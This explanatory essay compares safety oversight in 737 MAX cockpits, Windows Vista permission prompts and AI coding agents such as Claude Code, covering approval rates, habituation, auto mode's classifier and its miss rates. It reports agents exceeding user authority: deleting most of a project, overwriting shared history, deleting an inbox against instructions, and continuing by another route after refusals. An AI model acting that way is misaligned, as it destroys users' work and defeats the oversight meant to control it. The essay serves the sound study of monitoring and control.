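After the crashes, Congress set a deadline of December 2022 for the FAA to finish approving any airliner without a modern alerting system. Boeing still lacked approval for the MAX 7 and MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions of the MAX. According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, Congress waived the deadline for both that month, on condition that airlines later retrofit their aircraft. The amended rule covers only designs submitted for approval on or after 27 December 2020, according to the FAA's *Implementation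 of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). That let the MAX 7 and MAX 10 keep the older type of alerting system.

In return, every version of the MAX must get two improvements or their equivalents. The first is a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which estimates the angle from other flight data and can help identify which physical sensor is wrong. The second lets pilots shut off stall and overspeed warnings. Both address problems from the accidents, in which stall warnings continued although the aircraft were not stalling. Neither gives the MAX the full fault display and alert prioritization of EICAS.

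Both deadlines run from the date the FAA approved the MAX 10. One year after that date, the FAA may no longer issue a first airworthiness certificate to a MAX whose design lacks the improvements. After three years, nobody may operate a MAX without them. The FAA's *Safety Enhancements to Flightcrew Alerting on Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft*, a guidance notice for airlines, adds that the manufacturer must pay for them.

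The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew-alerting system (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October. The resulting deadlines are October 2027 for newly certificated aircraft and October 2029 for the existing fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Airlines were still waiting for both models in early December. Boeing was days from delivering the first MAX 7 to Southwest (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest*). Canada expected to approve the MAX 10 within weeks, which would let Boeing deliver the first one to WestJet (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

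Airlines can therefore keep flying older MAX aircraft without the improvements for more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash. In its 2025 guidance, the FAA told them to expect Boeing's instructions for installing the necessary hardware only after the MAX 10 was certified.

### Whether a common cockpit reduces errors

Boeing defended the exemption partly on safety grounds, arguing that pilots who move between versions of the 737 are less likely to make mistakes if the cockpits work alike. Different alerting systems could require different responses to the same failure, and a pilot might use both systems in one week.

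Earlier accidents give the argument some support. The trainee on Asiana Flight 214 expected the 777 to have a protection he knew from the A320. Investigators thought the captain of China Airlines Flight 140 might have carried over a habit from the 747. Those pilots had changed aircraft permanently, whereas a pilot in a mixed 737 fleet would have to switch back and forth between versions and would have little time in an emergency to remember which one they were flying.

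But the argument depends on the aircraft behaving alike, and MCAS made the MAX behave differently from the NG in ways pilots could not see. Boeing kept the controls and training similar while changing what happened when a pilot pulled back against the trim. With a visibly different control or an hour in a simulator, pilots would at least have known there was something new to learn.

The argument for commonality gets stronger each time a regulator accepts it. In 2012 Boeing cited commonality with older 737s as a reason to leave EICAS off the MAX. Ten years later, the MAX aircraft already in service had become another reason to leave it off the MAX 7 and MAX 10. By that reasoning, a manufacturer could postpone a safer cockpit for as long as it kept selling the old one. Boeing also has a commercial interest in commonality, and advertises the MAX 10 as building on the family's "common architecture"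 (Boeing, 2026).

Aircraft approval rules can encourage the same habit. Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to the original 737 design, so reviewers concentrated on the changes and the areas they affected. The international panel warned that this approach can miss the effect of small changes on the whole aircraft and its crew. A special committee set up by the US transportation secretary did not think that certifying the MAX as a new design would have helped. Experts told the committee that doing so would have produced neither closer scrutiny nor a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called that conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new design would have had to meet the current alerting rules.

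Congress's retrofit condition is a reasonable answer to Boeing's argument, since it keeps MAX cockpits alike by improving all of them. But the law does not require the same upgrades on the older NG, so pilots who fly both will have to remember which aircraft has them.

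## Approval dialogs before AI agents: Windows Vista

A person uses a brake pedal or a control column to intervene in something the machine is already doing, but uses an approval dialog to decide beforehand whether the machine may act.

Approval dialogs were familiar on personal computers long before AI agents used them. From 2004, Internet Explorer on Windows XP displayed one before running a program from the internet. Early versions of Firefox displayed another when they could not verify a website's identity, and the user could accept the site's credentials permanently, accept them temporarily or reject them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) describe a 2006 laboratory test of the Firefox dialog by Dhamija and colleagues. The 22 participants knew to look for signs of fake websites, but 15 quickly clicked through the dialog without reading it, and only one could later tell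 the researchers what it said.

Microsoft later built much more of its security around such dialogs. In Windows Vista, which went on sale to consumers in January 2007, a feature called User Account Control (UAC) required approval for changes that affected the whole computer.

### What a Vista prompt authorised

Most people used Windows through an account with full administrator rights, so any program they ran could change any file or setting, including those that kept out malicious software. Programmers had come to rely on those rights, and some restrictions also made standard accounts impractical. In *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control* (2007), the Microsoft engineer Mark Russinovich gives the example of travellers who needed administrator rights on Windows XP to change the time zone, because XP treated that as changing the clock.

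Vista gave each administrator two identities at logon, one with standard rights for everyday use and one with full rights that Windows used only after the user approved a request. A prompt appeared when the user installed software, turned off the firewall, or ran a program whose maker had declared that it needed full rights. Windows also prompted for programs that appeared to need them, for example those with "setup", "install" or "update" in the file name.

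The screen then dimmed and a box appeared on a separate desktop, where malicious software in the user's account could not alter it. A blue stripe marked a component of Windows, a grey one marked software digitally signed by another publisher, and an orange one marked unsigned software. The box named the program and, if it was signed, the publisher. An administrator could click "Continue" or "Cancel". Someone with a standard account had to enter an administrator's password.

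Clicking "Continue" started the program with full administrator rights. According to Microsoft, each approval applied only to that process. But it covered everything the process did while it ran. Russinovich points out that the dialogs identify the program but "say nothing about what it will do when it executes". A user who approved a game's installer also gave it the power to turn off the firewall. Russinovich described these approvals as a convenience rather than a security boundary, because malicious software could tamper with an approved program.

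### How often people said yes

In October 2008, Fathi, the vice-president responsible for the core of the operating system, published *User Account Control* on Microsoft's Windows 7 engineering blog. The post gives figures from customers who had agreed to share data. In these figures, a session runs from logon to logoff, or for up to 24 hours.

| | Vista at first | After Service Pack 1 (2008) |
|---|---|---|
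| Sessions with at least one prompt | 50% | 33% |
| Programs and tasks causing prompts | 775,312 | 168,149 |
| Windows components among the 50 most frequent causes | 17 | 29 |
| Prompts that home administrators approved | 89% | 91% |

Fathi worried that people were approving out of habit, but the approval rate alone doesn't prove this. Most people who see a prompt after starting an installer want the software, so even a careful reader would nearly always click "Continue". A prompt works if the user refuses the rare request that should be refused, and the overall approval rate doesn't measure that. Approval rates for AI coding agents have the same problem.

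More worrying, only 13% of participants in one Microsoft laboratory study could give specific details about why they had seen a UAC prompt, and some did not remember seeing one. A person who cannot remember a prompt probably did not weigh it carefully. Fathi does not say how many people took part.

### Pressure on software makers

Microsoft also intended UAC to make programmers stop demanding administrator rights they didn't need, which could work even if nobody read the prompts. Many programs needlessly saved a user's settings in a system-wide folder. When older programs did this, Vista could redirect the files to the user's own area without a prompt. But a program that requested full rights, or that Windows had listed as needing them, triggered a prompt every time it started. Its maker could end these prompts by rewriting the program to work with standard rights.

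This seems to have worked. The number of programs and tasks causing prompts fell by 78%, and Fathi credited software makers with updating their products. He also expected prompts to become less frequent as computers aged, since people install most of their software when a machine is new. The fall in sessions with prompts therefore overstates the effect of better software. Microsoft also did some of the work itself. Its blog post *reducing elevation prompts in rc1*, from before Vista's release, describes compatibility fixes for a popular webcam program and for Microsoft's own Messenger updater, both of which had requested full rights at every logon.

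Microsoft improved Windows more slowly than other companies fixed their programs. Windows still caused about 40% of all prompts, and its components made up a growing share of the top sources of prompts. This campaign took up the time of users, who could not rewrite the software. One complained about having to confirm "what I just told the computer to do", and some experienced users switched UAC off.

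In Windows 7, Microsoft acted on that complaint. Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* explains that the new default kept prompts for changes by programs but dropped them when users changed Windows settings themselves. The amount of prompting was also a Windows setting, and Microsoft at first planned no prompt for changing it, so a malicious program that could imitate the user's clicks might have turned the prompts off without the user noticing. After criticism, the company agreed in February 2009 to add a prompt for that change, as Prince (2009) reported for eWeek.

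### Rare requests and habituation

An approval dialog works as a safeguard only if requests are rare enough to get attention, the text describes what will happen, and the user knows enough to judge it. In Vista's first months, requests were frequent. Design changes reduced the number of prompts, but people who had already learned to click through them might keep doing so.

Psychologists call this learned inattention "habituation." *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) reviews earlier experiments on it. In one, Kim and Wogalter repeatedly showed participants the same warning until they paid less attention to it. A new design made participants more alert, but their attention dropped again when the old design returned.

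The habit can also carry over to a new dialog. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) tested 12 versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary made people less likely to consent. The more closely a dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more often people accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell suggest that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept. This explanation fits the pattern well, but it is an inference, because the experiment recorded clicks and not people's past experience. Designers who copy a familiar dialog may therefore find that people pay as little attention to the copy as they have learned to pay to the original.

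Field data from Google's Chrome browser show a similar pattern. Chrome warns users when a site's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity, has a fault. Akhawe and Felt found that users clicked through 82% of warnings about the most common fault, an issuer the browser did not trust, but only 57% of warnings about expired certificates. Users also clicked through the common warning faster. Familiarity may not fully explain the difference, because a site with an untrusted issuer triggers the warning on every visit, while an expired certificate often appears on a site that used to work normally.

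Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested whether a dialog could be designed to reduce habituation. They showed participants the same dialog many times with irrelevant information in one field, then replaced it with information participants needed to make the right choice. Some versions delayed the risky option until the participant had, for example, dragged the mouse across the field or waited for its text to appear. Participants who saw the researchers' preferred versions were two to three times more likely to notice the change than those who saw an ordinary dialog.

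In a more realistic experiment, the researchers invited people to review online games and then showed them what looked like a Windows installation prompt. For some participants, the publisher was "Miicr0s0ft" instead of Microsoft. The best designs reduced the share who chose the less safe option by up to half. However, an online experiment can't show whether a delay still works after months of daily use. The researchers expected their strictest version, which made people retype the publisher's name, to be quite annoying. Delays like these suit occasional, serious decisions better than prompts that appear in every other session.

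### What the text explained

Android's early permission system described the effects of approval in more detail than UAC did. After pressing "Download", a user saw a list of what the app would be able to do, such as reading contacts or sending text messages, and had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied this system in *Android Permissions*, surveying 308 users online and interviewing 25 others, whom they also watched installing apps on their own phones.

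Few people looked at the permissions list. About 17% of those surveyed said they had looked at it during their last installation. Among the 24 people in the laboratory results, four looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but didn't look, and ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about the list said they used to read it but had stopped. Habituation may explain this inattention, since permission warnings appeared for about 90% of apps.

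Those who did read the list could easily misunderstand it. Only eight of 302 people answered all three questions about permissions correctly. A correct answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one correct option. The wording caused some of the confusion. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it allowed credit card charges as knew that it allowed calls.

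Even the researchers wrote one question assuming, wrongly, that the camera permission covered only taking new pictures and videos. They later discovered that any app could view or edit the phone's photo library without permission, and had to change the correct answer. If security researchers could get this wrong, someone installing an app had little hope of working it out from the list.

Better text can help. When Microsoft tested new UAC dialogs for Windows 7, Fathi reported, 83% of participants could explain why they were seeing one. The new dialogs highlighted verified publishers and showed where a file had come from. But users still could not learn from the prompt what the program would do, because Windows could not predict it. Some designers of AI agents have since tried to build prompts around the consequences of an action.

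### Judging the risk

The best evidence that people don't simply ignore security messages comes from browser warnings. Akhawe and Felt measured responses to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome in mid-2013. The table shows how often users continued to the site despite a warning.

| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site with malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing site, which imitates a real one to steal information | 9.1% | 18.0% |
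| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

These rates are much lower than UAC's 91% approval rate, but the prompts served different purposes. Nearly every malware and phishing warning was correct, and the browser advised people to leave. A UAC prompt usually concerned software the user wanted.

The gap between the two certificate warnings has several causes. Firefox saved a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Someone who turned back from one faulty site but clicked through to a second one nine times would have a 50% click-through rate in Firefox and 90% in Chrome, despite behaving identically. Chrome also blocked some important sites when their certificates failed, which removed warnings that people might have heeded.

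To test the effect of design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues (2014), in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*, put a copy of Firefox's warning into Chrome. Click-through fell from 67.9% to 56.1%, and they estimated that design accounted for between a third and half of the gap in click-through between the browsers. Adding a picture of a policeman to Chrome's own warning did not reduce click-through. Of the people who made the first click needed to pass the Firefox copy, 98% also made the second, so a simple extra click did little to make people reconsider.

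Google then tried to write a warning that people would understand. In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues removed the technical terms and compared the new text with that of four existing browser warnings. Understanding remained low for all of them. But the new warning also had a bright blue button for leaving the site and hid the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". After Google released it, the share of warnings that users heeded rose from 37% to 62%.

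The assumption that users know enough to judge was therefore wrong for most people in the Android and certificate studies, even with better wording. Google got safer behaviour by steering people towards an answer it had already chosen, which works when the designer knows which answer is safer. Microsoft could not have made "Cancel" the bright button on every UAC prompt without obstructing software that people wanted. Website owners can use the same technique for their own benefit. In a field experiment on cookie notices, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019) found that highlighting the "Accept" button raised acceptance on phones from 39% to 51%.

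People still know some things that software cannot determine. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues give the example of a wireless network whose owner the user knows and trusts. Vista users likewise knew whether they had just tried to install something, and if they hadn't, a prompt was a good reason to click "Cancel". They could judge this without understanding administrator rights, provided they were still reading the prompts.

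## Permission prompts in coding agents: Claude Code

Unlike a Vista user starting an installer, someone using a coding agent states a goal and lets the agent choose the commands, so they often first see a command in the permission prompt.

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. It works in a terminal or code editor, where it reads and changes files and runs shell commands. According to Anthropic's March 2026 announcement *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default at that time was for the agent to ask for approval before every file write and shell command.

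### From request to approval

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to remove old build files and recompile a project. The AI model proposes the command `make clean && make`. Make is a tool that follows instructions in a project file called the Makefile. The first half of the command runs the instructions labelled "clean", and the second half rebuilds the program.

The software around the model, called the harness, checks the command against the programmer's saved permissions. If none matches, the harness pauses and displays the command. The programmer can refuse it, allow it once, or allow it and save an allow-rule, a permission that lets later matching commands run without a prompt. If the programmer approves, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model, which proposes its next action.

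Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that this loop can repeat hundreds of times in a session. Not every step needs approval, but Wang, Li and Tian (2026) write in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that one request to reorganise a program's login code can set off dozens of prompts.

### What the command leaves out

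The prompt shows the exact command, but the programmer may learn as little from it about what will happen as from Vista's dialog. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`. In one project, the "clean" instructions delete a folder of build files, while in another they delete the source code and the project's entire history. The prompt is identical in both, so to tell them apart the programmer would have to open the Makefile, and any scripts it calls, before approving the command.

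Reading the command more strictly doesn't solve this. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool did hidden damage, and gave each one a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They had an AI model approve or block the commands. When the model had only the conversation and the command, it wrongly blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. The researchers then ran each command in an isolated copy of the project and gave the same model a short report of its effects, which reduced wrong blocks to 1.0% and harm to 7.8%. The study tested models, and a programmer may know what is in their own Makefile, but one who doesn't has no more information than the model had without the report.

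Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after a user had asked it to replace one word in a file. To review the change, the user had to read a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, prepared an error message, replaced the word and searched the file for the old and new words. One option was to approve the script and stop future prompts for `sed -i`, a command for editing files, which would have allowed later edits the user had not seen.

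### How other agents divide the decisions

Most agents combine prompts with fixed boundaries. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems that Wang and colleagues examined in April 2026, 15 asked for approval while running and 16 let users limit where the agent could act. The table shows how four coding agents treated their own file tools, according to Zhong and colleagues. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a shell command can reach.

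| Agent | Changing files in the project | Files outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, asking manually | Asks | Asks | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses changes | On, but can ask to run a command outside it |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | On, but can ask to run a command outside it |
| Copilot in VS Code | Asks | Refuses | Optional |

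Codex relies more on its sandbox and less on the user. This means fewer prompts, but the sandbox cannot protect the files inside it, which usually include the project. It can also block legitimate commands, and the harness then offers to run them without the sandbox. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers led some users to switch the sandbox off.

The products also differ in how long an approval lasts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that GitHub's Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish approving one action from granting permission for a session or longer. OpenAI trained the agent it launched inside ChatGPT in July 2025 to ask before actions with real-world consequences, such as a purchase, rather than before every step. Codex can also hand approvals to an automatic reviewer, but by default that reviewer handles only requests to go beyond the workspace.

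### How often people approve

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. As with Vista, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. If the model improved between March and August, users would have had less to refuse.

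In plan mode, Claude Code explores the project and writes a plan of its changes before editing anything. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and describes the task in terms the user already understands. The same users are evidently willing to say no when they get a question they can answer. But the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a better one, and the option reads "No, keep planning". Many rejections probably concern taste or approach.

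Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the approval rates suggest. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several descriptions of their habits. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

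The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The more useful finding is that more than three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than others. That's a sensible way to ration effort, but it works only if they can tell from the request that it will write or delete something, which they often can't when a command runs a script.

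### The spread of allow-rules

A Vista approval covered one program until it closed, whereas an allow-rule covers every future command that matches it, including commands for tasks the user has not yet set.

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every shell command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which run whatever program they receive. Anthropic considers these rules nearly equivalent to allowing everything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

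The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts users still saw. If users had already exempted their most routine commands, those prompts should have deserved more thought than average, so the rate is slightly more worrying than it looks.

People write broad rules because a rule for one exact command stops matching as soon as the agent changes a file name, whereas a rule for all Python programs prevents further prompts for them. But the user sees only one command when granting permission for many others. Wang and colleagues observe that these permissions tend to widen because nothing in the products narrows them. Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

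Turning off a safeguard can cause damage much later. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user who turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

That case is one of 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, in which coding agents damaged, lost or leaked files, or had a flaw that could let them do so. Zhong and colleagues judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, a prompt had appeared but did not give the user enough information to decide. Some reports fell into both groups. They also found weaknesses in the harness in 218 of the 290 reports and mistakes by the model in 168.

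Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused loss or exposure that the user could not fully reverse. The 290 reports can't be used to estimate how often agents cause damage, because people report dramatic losses more readily than small ones and nobody knows how many sessions passed without incident.

### Experienced users interrupt more

As users gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is the work the agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping.

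Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy rather than a loss of interest. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent proceed and step in when it goes wrong. This explanation is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply technical information it lacked.

But interruptions would have increased somewhat anyway, because users who have switched off prompts can no longer refuse an action at a prompt. Objections that once counted as refusals now count as interruptions. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reached 750 sessions may also have differed at the outset from those who gave up after ten.

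Interrupting also works only if the user has time to react. A user can often stop a misguided redesign that takes the agent ten minutes, but will rarely catch a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. Long turns are a problem too, because few people will keep watching the terminal. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1% ran for more than 45 minutes. A person who has left the room can neither approve actions nor intervene, which limits Anthropic's otherwise sound argument that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters rather than approving everything.

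### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Testing whether people notice dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic arranged this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers thought they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study concerned permission prompts.

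Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, because only the displayed text had changed. The researchers also gave the same commands to Claude Code's action classifier, a model that checks a proposed action and allows or blocks it in place of a person.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it had allowed. Both stopped another 137, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

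| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having people review the commands that the classifier allows would add little protection. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, about 5%, so their review would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%. To stop those six, people would have had to review everything the classifier let through, including all the harmless commands. Having the classifier check the commands that people approve is much more useful, since it blocked 88% of the dangerous commands that testers had approved.

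The two checks also seem to have failed on similar commands. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few to be confident in this pattern. If it holds, a second check adds less than its own success rate suggests.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits earlier research on habituation to computer warnings, but it might also partly reflect which testers saw that many prompts, since those who approve everything quickly see more. Even 17% is a poor result. If testers had always refused at that rate, including on the 116 commands the classifier missed, they would have caught about 20 of those, for a combined rate of roughly 91%.

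An obvious limit of the study is that nothing in it belonged to the testers. A programmer working on their own project may recognise the name of the live database, remember which folder has no backup, and care a great deal about losing either. Salerno and colleagues found that 31% of their respondents were more careful at work than on personal projects, so the stakes do affect attention. Familiarity can also make people less careful, since a programmer who has approved a hundred commands in the same project may expect the next one to be harmless too. The experiment can show that a prompt by itself does not make a person check a command, but not how often a developer would approve the same command against their own company's servers.

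The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side stopped in the study. Its March figures make indiscriminate blocking unlikely, because the classifier at that time stopped only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those using the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so users who follow this advice will do their most dangerous work with manual approval.

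### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the system built around this classifier auto mode and describes its original design as three layers. The first allows actions that only read or search, and those covered by a narrow allow-rule. The second allows edits to files inside the project, because programmers can normally review and reverse them with version control, the software that records a project's history. The third sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. Auto mode suspends very broad allow-rules while it runs, because they would let most commands skip the classifier.

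The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that a persuasive argument cannot influence the decision. It also withholds the files and web pages the agent has read, since those might contain hostile instructions. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If the answer is no, it makes a slower second pass, reasoning through the case before deciding.

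The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, not just whether it would help with the task. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. If the agent starts deleting branches from the shared server, the classifier should block it, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops and returns to manual prompts. These prompts are rare, which should help people pay attention. But they appear after the agent has repeatedly tried actions the classifier flagged as dangerous, and the user may not have been following the work. Bainbridge described the same difficulty among plant operators who had to take over a process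 they had not been running.

Refusing a request also leaves some doubt about what the agent will do next. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several of Codex's requests and then watched it continue by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route was consistent with what they had meant by refusing. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach.

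### The 17% miss rate

In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It missed 17%, or about nine of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a project), and the agent might overwrite part of the shared history to do it. The request is related to the action but doesn't authorise it. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of something similar earlier in the session as consent. The broad allow-rules involve the same error by extending permission for one action to cover another.

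Wang and colleagues had argued in April that a model cannot fully replace the person, because requests are vague and whether an action is acceptable may depend on facts that only the user knows. They also cited industry practice, since none of the 21 products relied on a model alone to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. Anthropic's later change of default weakened the argument from industry practice, but the first argument still explains the misses well. Even a better classifier that interprets vague requests more carefully can't recover a limit that the user never mentioned.

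Anthropic said auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. The August experiment suggests that few people review every action carefully, at least when they are working on somebody else's code.

### Independent tests of auto mode

Researchers outside the company have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because more than a third of all the actions that changed something never reached the classifier. Of the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the acceptable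 ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict the 17% figure, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. Their result shows how auto mode handled its hardest cases in early April, a few weeks after its release. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project is public and whether it contains unsaved work. In a later exercise with the safety company Apollo Research, which attacked the system with invented scenarios, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

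Wu and colleagues tested auto mode in October on their tasks with hidden damage, and 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. When they kept Claude Code and the same models but based each permission decision on a trial run of the command, the figure was 6.9%. They used an OpenAI model in place of Anthropic's classifier, so the result is better evidence about the design than about the product's actual miss rate. The tasks were also unusual, since most build tools do not secretly delete source code.

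Even so, the design inherits a weakness from the old prompt, which assumed that the text of a command shows what will happen. Anthropic replaced the prompt's inattentive reader with an attentive one, and the tester experiment suggests that this helps a great deal with commands that look dangerous. But the new reader still relies mainly on the text of the command.

An outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs had better results for auto mode. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through hostile content, and none succeeded with auto mode on. Codex with its automatic reviewer was hijacked in 5.83% of attempts. The Claude result mostly reflects how well the models themselves resisted, because the latest Claude models were hijacked in only 0.09% of attempts on average with no permission checks at all. OpenAI had also released a new version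 of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

### Auto mode as the default

Auto mode began as an optional preview in March 2026. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, now lists auto mode as the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Users can choose another default, and organisations can turn auto mode off. The documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

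Most people keep the default they receive, so changing it probably matters more than any improvement to the prompt would have. The change is likely an improvement for someone who was already approving 97% of requests. With manual approval, the absence of a prompt usually meant that the agent was only reading, but in auto mode it can also mean that a classifier has judged a command acceptable.

Like pilots, users now also have to keep track of modes. Claude Code shows the current mode in a status bar, and pressing Shift+Tab switches to the next one. But if a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it, so a user who only means to switch modes could approve the plan by mistake, a classic mode error. According to the documentation, users who only want to leave plan mode should press Escape first.

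Approving a plan can also change the mode. The first option is normally "Yes, and use auto mode", and a separate one keeps manual approval of edits. A user who has read the plan closely may therefore agree to both the plan and the end of most prompts while the agent carries it out. This is reasonable if the plan is specific, since it uses the person's attention where they seem most willing to give it. It is less reasonable if the plan is as vague as "tidy up the database", because the agent then decides what needs tidying.

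Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Six months before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had called these stops an important kind of oversight, after finding that on complex tasks Claude paused to ask more often than people interrupted it. According to the documentation, Claude still asks if the user's request explicitly depends on it, so a user who wants the agent to check before guessing now has to say so.

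## Chat as the control channel: the OpenClaw inbox deletion

Many people instruct AI agents through a chat thread, a format that designers borrowed from messaging apps and chatbots. The format is based on the assumptions that the two sides take turns, that nothing happens between messages, that the thread contains everything relevant, and that anyone who has read the reply has seen the work.

These assumptions suit a chatbot. If it gives a bad recipe, the user can ask for a better one before cooking anything. An agent, however, may work for hours between messages, changing things as it goes, and the user may need to interrupt it before it finishes. Much of what it reads never appears in the thread, and its final message reports work that has already taken effect.

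### Summer Yue's inbox

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), it began in November 2025 as Warelay, a relay for WhatsApp messages, so the chat channel came before the agent.

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that she had told OpenClaw to "confirm before acting" and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. Willison quotes her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation. She had asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary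 to make room. Yue wrote that her instruction was lost in the process.
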